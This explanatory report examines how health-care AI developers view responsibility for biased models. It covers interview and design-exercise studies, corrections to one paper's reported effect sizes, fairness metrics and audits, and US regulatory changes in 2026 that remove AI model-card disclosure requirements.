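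Responsibility can also disappear without anyone deliberately avoiding it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, analyzed 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals and argued that some arrangements spread accountability across so many people that nobody has to answer for a harm. They added that some organizations benefit from this unclear accountability and have reason to maintain it. In health care, the records staff, data scientist, software company, hospital and doctor could each blame another. Nguyen and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI agents that act with little supervision and did not study hospitals, but their argument suggests that the eight types of statement may also partly reflect how companies divide the work.

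### Comparable studies of developers

Researchers had heard similar arguments before. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers ultimately passed responsibility to users, even when committed to preventing harm. The one who worked on health care AI took this responsibility more personally than the others, because some users' well-being depended directly on the work. *This is Just a Prototype*, which Cho's team cites to support its own findings, describes developers who had ethical concerns but considered them irrelevant to their current projects. A developer in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) denied being accountable for whether a system would still work in 10 years, because that was "not under our control".

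These studies rely on what developers told interviewers. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, came closer to observing behavior. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organization that was trying to introduce responsible AI procedures. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment forms afterward, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

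Nahar and colleagues report findings very close to those of "Not in my AI", in an organization that already had training, templates and staff to help. They suspect that news coverage had taught data scientists to associate fairness only with race and gender, so the data scientists saw no issue in projects that involved neither. Project teams also gave fairness concerns less weight than client deadlines. The study covered only one organization, outside health care, and the researchers could not record the meetings.

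Cho's interviews took place before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. A more recent study, *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026), drew on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions, seven of them graduate students or research assistants. The participants' main concern was bias from data that underrepresented people of color, and one said that a model for radiation therapy did not seem fair to Black or Asian patients. Participants also worried about colleagues using ChatGPT to skip steps in their research.

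Most of the developers had learned about ethics informally. One had studied it in medical school but paid no attention to it in machine learning research until journal reviewers raised it. Another said, "I'm not really focused on ethics. I tend to focus more on accuracy". That developer would have no basis for choosing between the two thresholds in the claims example.

The academics thought large technology companies brought commercial pressure into hospitals, and feared those companies would not check their products carefully enough. But the academics had trouble resolving ethical problems too, even without a product to sell. They said others expected them to deal with bias but gave them little training or support. A lack of practical help may therefore matter as well as the profit motive. However, this is weak evidence for comparing universities with companies, because it comes from only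 13 people, who spoke in front of colleagues, some of them perhaps senior.

Although some recent evidence shows developers avoiding responsibility, those interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* felt responsible for making systems that predicted well and reduced bias. They and the clinicians mostly thought that no person or organization could be held solely responsible, and wanted to share the duty. Patients were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong or upsetting.

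## Cho's remedies and the evidence for them

Cho and her co-authors have proposed five remedies: standards for data quality, clinical experts on development teams, ethics training for developers, company values that support them, and government regulation. They have tested only the training, in design exercises with 20 developers.

### The five proposals

In the Stanford Medicine profile, Cho called for data quality standards but did not say what they should require. Nichol and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper that regulatory guidance could standardize parts of model evaluation, such as performance metrics. A data standard might set rules for how hospitals record race or diagnoses, while a performance standard would require developers to report the same types of error rates.

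The 2022 paper also recommends putting people with deep clinical knowledge on development teams, as some developers had suggested in interviews. Participant 14 said that working with colleagues from other fields helped the team check that its predictions were useful. The Duke sepsis project suggests that this remedy has limits. Its team included an emergency physician but learned of the delay in testing Hispanic children only from another Duke researcher. A clinician may know a disease well without knowing how care for it differs between groups.

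Nichol and colleagues want employers to bring their values closer to those of their developers and to encourage developers to see that they can influence a design. Participant 25 described colleagues who asked how they would feel if the model were making predictions about them. A written code of ethics is probably not enough. The group's 2023 paper cites an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in which a computing association's code had no observed effect on design decisions compared with a control group. It also cites Heger, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2020), who concluded that a company has to align its mission statement, incentives, teams and individual staff.

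The case for government regulation is based on doubts about self-regulation. Nichol and colleagues argued in 2022 that their findings supported rules written by government, partly because companies that sell efficiency have conflicts of interest. A year later they added that education may be necessary but will not be sufficient if developers do not accept a role in preventing harm. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, however, den Braven and colleagues wrote that because regulation is unsettled, there is a need to rely more on developers to regulate themselves. The two views are compatible, since someone can prefer government rules and train developers in the meantime, but the second depends heavily on that training being effective.

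Cho told Stanford Medicine that companies and health systems ultimately have to take responsibility, and that it is "hard to completely pin responsibility on developers" for how others use a tool after its release. Her training therefore focuses on the design stage, when developers have the most influence.

### The design exercises

Den Braven and colleagues recruited people in the United States who used electronic health records to build machine learning for health care. The researchers invited 28 of the 47 people who took a screening survey, and 20 completed the study in five groups of four. Each group met on video for 90 minutes and worked on a shared online whiteboard. The researchers barely mentioned ethics because they wanted to see whether participants would raise it themselves, although the profile describes the sessions as ethics training.

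The groups planned three projects about people with prediabetes who go on to develop diabetes. The first was a research project, and the second was a tool for a health system. The third was the same as the second, except that the developers also received their own care from that health system. For each project, participants wrote ideas alone on virtual sticky notes, then discussed them and arranged them into a plan.

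The researchers sorted the 370 notes into five categories. A note could belong to more than one.

| Category | Research project (153 notes) | Tool for a health system (138 notes) | Tool for their own health system (79 notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | 104 (68.0%) | 93 (67.4%) | 18 (22.8%) |
| Data work | 62 (40.5%) | 28 (20.3%) | 15 (19.0%) |
| Stakeholders | 6 (3.9%) | 22 (15.9%) | 52 (65.8%) |
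| Implementation | 11 (7.2%) | 26 (18.8%) | 17 (21.5%) |
| Social and ethical issues | 5 (3.3%) | 10 (7.2%) | 23 (29.1%) |

Stakeholder notes concerned the interests of anyone other than the developers, such as patients and doctors. Their share rose sharply in the third task, as did the share of notes on social and ethical issues. The shares rose partly because participants wrote far fewer notes in total and may not have repeated technical points. But the number of notes in both categories also more than doubled between the second and third tasks, so participants were also raising new concerns.

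The recordings showed a similar change. In the first task, 12 of the 20 developers talked about patients as sources of data, without suggesting that anyone consult them. In the second, the number who talked about collaborating with colleagues rose from one to eight, but the developers still talked about patients mostly as sources of data. Only one developer spoke as a patient in the first two tasks, compared with 10 in the third.

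Some of the new concerns were practical. One developer wanted to make sure the tool didn't lengthen waits for appointments or laboratory results, and another asked about a backup plan for automatic diagnosis. Participant 1017 planned to pay more attention to fairness and to "populations that are not similar to me". The participant also worried that being a patient would create a conflict of interest and could bias the model.

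An earlier abstract, Cho's *Facilitating Patient and Clinician Value Considerations into AI for Precision Medicine* (2024), reports a more striking result from the same exercises, with two reflective statements in the first task, six in the second and 44 in the third. These counts include remarks about how the exercise related to participants' jobs, so they are broader than the number who spoke as patients. The researchers also twice asked participants to compare their answers across tasks, which would naturally prompt reflective statements.

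### Errors in the published figures

The paper's table of results contains mistakes. It gives totals of 217 notes for problem framing, 78 for stakeholders and 49 for implementation, but the figures for the three tasks add up to 215, 80 and 54. The percentages match the figures for each task, so these errors do not affect the main comparison. The text also gives 370 as the number of notes from the first two tasks, but that is the total for all three.

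The reported effect sizes are a bigger problem. Den Braven and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. When each note is either in a category or not, the standard formula is:

V = √(χ² ÷ number of notes)

Here χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the task made no difference. The paper reports a V of 0.77 for stakeholders and 0.69 for social and ethical issues, and describes both as very large. Those values appear to come from a calculation that includes only the notes in each category. With all 370 notes included, χ² for stakeholders is about 122 and V is about 0.57. For social and ethical issues, V is about 0.33. The change in stakeholder notes is still large, but the change in notes on social and ethical issues is more modest than the paper suggests.

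### Other explanations for the result

Every group did the tasks in the same order, and den Braven and colleagues acknowledge that growing familiarity may explain some of the change. By the third task, participants had already planned two similar projects and may have run out of technical ideas. The share of stakeholder notes had quadrupled between the first and second tasks, before anyone asked the developers to think of themselves as patients. A control group that repeated the second task unchanged would have shown how much of the later rise came from the new instruction.

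The statistical tests treat the 370 notes as independent, but each participant wrote several, and members of a group discussed and revised them together. A more cautious analysis would compare the five groups. Even if all five had moved in the same direction, a test that counted only direction would put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 16, above the usual cutoff of 1 in 20. The paper doesn't give results by group, and its authors accept that pooling the notes may have hidden differences.

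The third task also came close to prompting the result, because its scenario put the developers in the role of patients and notes about patients' interests counted as stakeholder notes. The rise in social and ethical notes is better evidence, since the added condition did not mention bias or privacy.

Asking developers to imagine themselves as patients poses a further difficulty for health equity. The patient in the third task is an employee who already gets care from the health system. People who rarely see a doctor, or who need an interpreter, may have problems that such a patient would never think of. Den Braven and colleagues did not test asking developers to imagine someone else instead. They cite research by Myers and colleagues suggesting that imagining oneself in another person's situation may do more to encourage helping. But participants in that experiment had heard the person's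 story, and a developer may never hear from the patients whom a model misses.

The researchers studied what developers wrote and said about an imaginary product while working with people they didn't know from previous projects. They did not follow participants beyond an exit interview, and nobody built a model that could be checked for bias. Several participants said they might work differently afterward. One participant, Peter Washington, who was then a graduate student, now includes ethics lessons in his computer science classes and credits Cho and her colleagues at Stanford, according to the profile. But he is one person and may already have been interested in ethics. The team plans to try the exercise with developers in real workplaces, where it could record whether they choose different labels or test more groups of patients.

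### Fairness metrics and audits

Washington also recommends checking for bias more directly with fairness metrics, which compare a model's performance between groups, such as the difference in false negative rates. He told Stanford Medicine that a developer who has demographic data can calculate them with a few lines of code, but that few teams do so as standard practice. *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning* (Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues, 2025) lists free software that can help, including Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, which check a model against several metrics and suggest ways to reduce bias.

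The advantage over Cho's exercises is that an audit of this kind examines the finished model, and someone outside the company can repeat it. But the auditor has to choose a metric, and metrics can disagree. In this invented example, a disease is twice as common in one group as in the other:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 |
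| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 95 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 47% | 30% |

The model is fair if fairness means missing the same share of sick people in each group, but not if it means that an alert should be equally reliable for everyone. A developer could make alerts for the second group more reliable by raising the alert threshold for that group, but the model would then miss more of its sick patients. As in the insurance claims example, someone has to decide which error is worse, and Cho wants to prepare developers for such decisions.

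An audit can also miss biased labels or a poorly chosen label, like the one in the cost algorithm. Training has an advantage here if it leads a team to question the label before building the model.

Hochheiser and colleagues tried this kind of investigation at a two-day event in February 2024. Sixteen clinicians and data specialists, in five teams, looked for bias in GOSSIS-1, a score that estimates the severity of illness in intensive care patients. No team found a clear case, but some raised possible problems, including unrepresentative data and differences between groups in how well predicted risks matched actual outcomes. This does not show that the score is fair, because the teams had little time, only one ran statistical tests, and none used the available data set from which the score was partly developed.

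The organizers concluded that finding bias is still largely manual work and that educating developers and clinicians may be the most promising response. This supports Cho's emphasis on education, although they did not measure whether participants had learned anything. For a product already in use, an audit seems more urgent than training because it can show which patients the model works poorly for now. Training may then help the people who choose the metric and act on the result.

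Outside checks can also reveal problems that a company has little reason to publicize. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and Medicare pays the vendors partly from the savings on denials. Records released after a lawsuit show that the AI in Texas approved 62 percent of requests, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI. Clinicians who reviewed the requests raised the figure to 84 percent, reversing more than half of the decisions not to approve. These figures combine all patients, so they can't show bias between groups, but without the human review nobody would have known how often the AI was wrong.

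### US rules in late 2026

Outside auditors and hospitals need information from a tool's developer, and a federal requirement to provide it is about to end. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers have also had to manage those risks. The requirement set no minimum standard for data quality, but it gave hospitals some of the information they would need to judge that quality.

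The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) released a rule on October 26, 2026, that ends both duties on December 28. The rule also affects much software unrelated to AI. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it cuts 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls the canceled disclosures AI model cards.

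ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, describes the certification program as voluntary and presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified removing the model cards by arguing that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, which is a good answer to ONC's first argument. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get it.

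In 2023, Nichol and colleagues noted that the FDA has authority over only the relatively small subset of predictive tools that count as medical devices. After testing the scheme that judged companies partly by their culture, the agency issued guidance on planned updates to AI devices. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their life cycle.

For many other tools, the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal protection, according to Nonalgorithmic. Protection against bias may also be weakened by a new US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule on Title VI, the civil rights law that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programs. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal harm from a policy that appears neutral, to establish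 discrimination under that law. Biased software usually causes this kind of harm, which can occur without intent. The Title VI change does not by itself repeal the nondiscrimination rule that ONC cited, and its consequences for AI tools are uncertain.

In *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (2026), Duff-Brown lists voluntary certification from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the hospital accreditor the Joint Commission, and the Coalition for Health AI, and warns that "voluntary means uneven". In the accompanying interview, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, says that evaluating and monitoring AI is expensive and difficult. She finds it hard to imagine that every health care organization will do it without a legal requirement.
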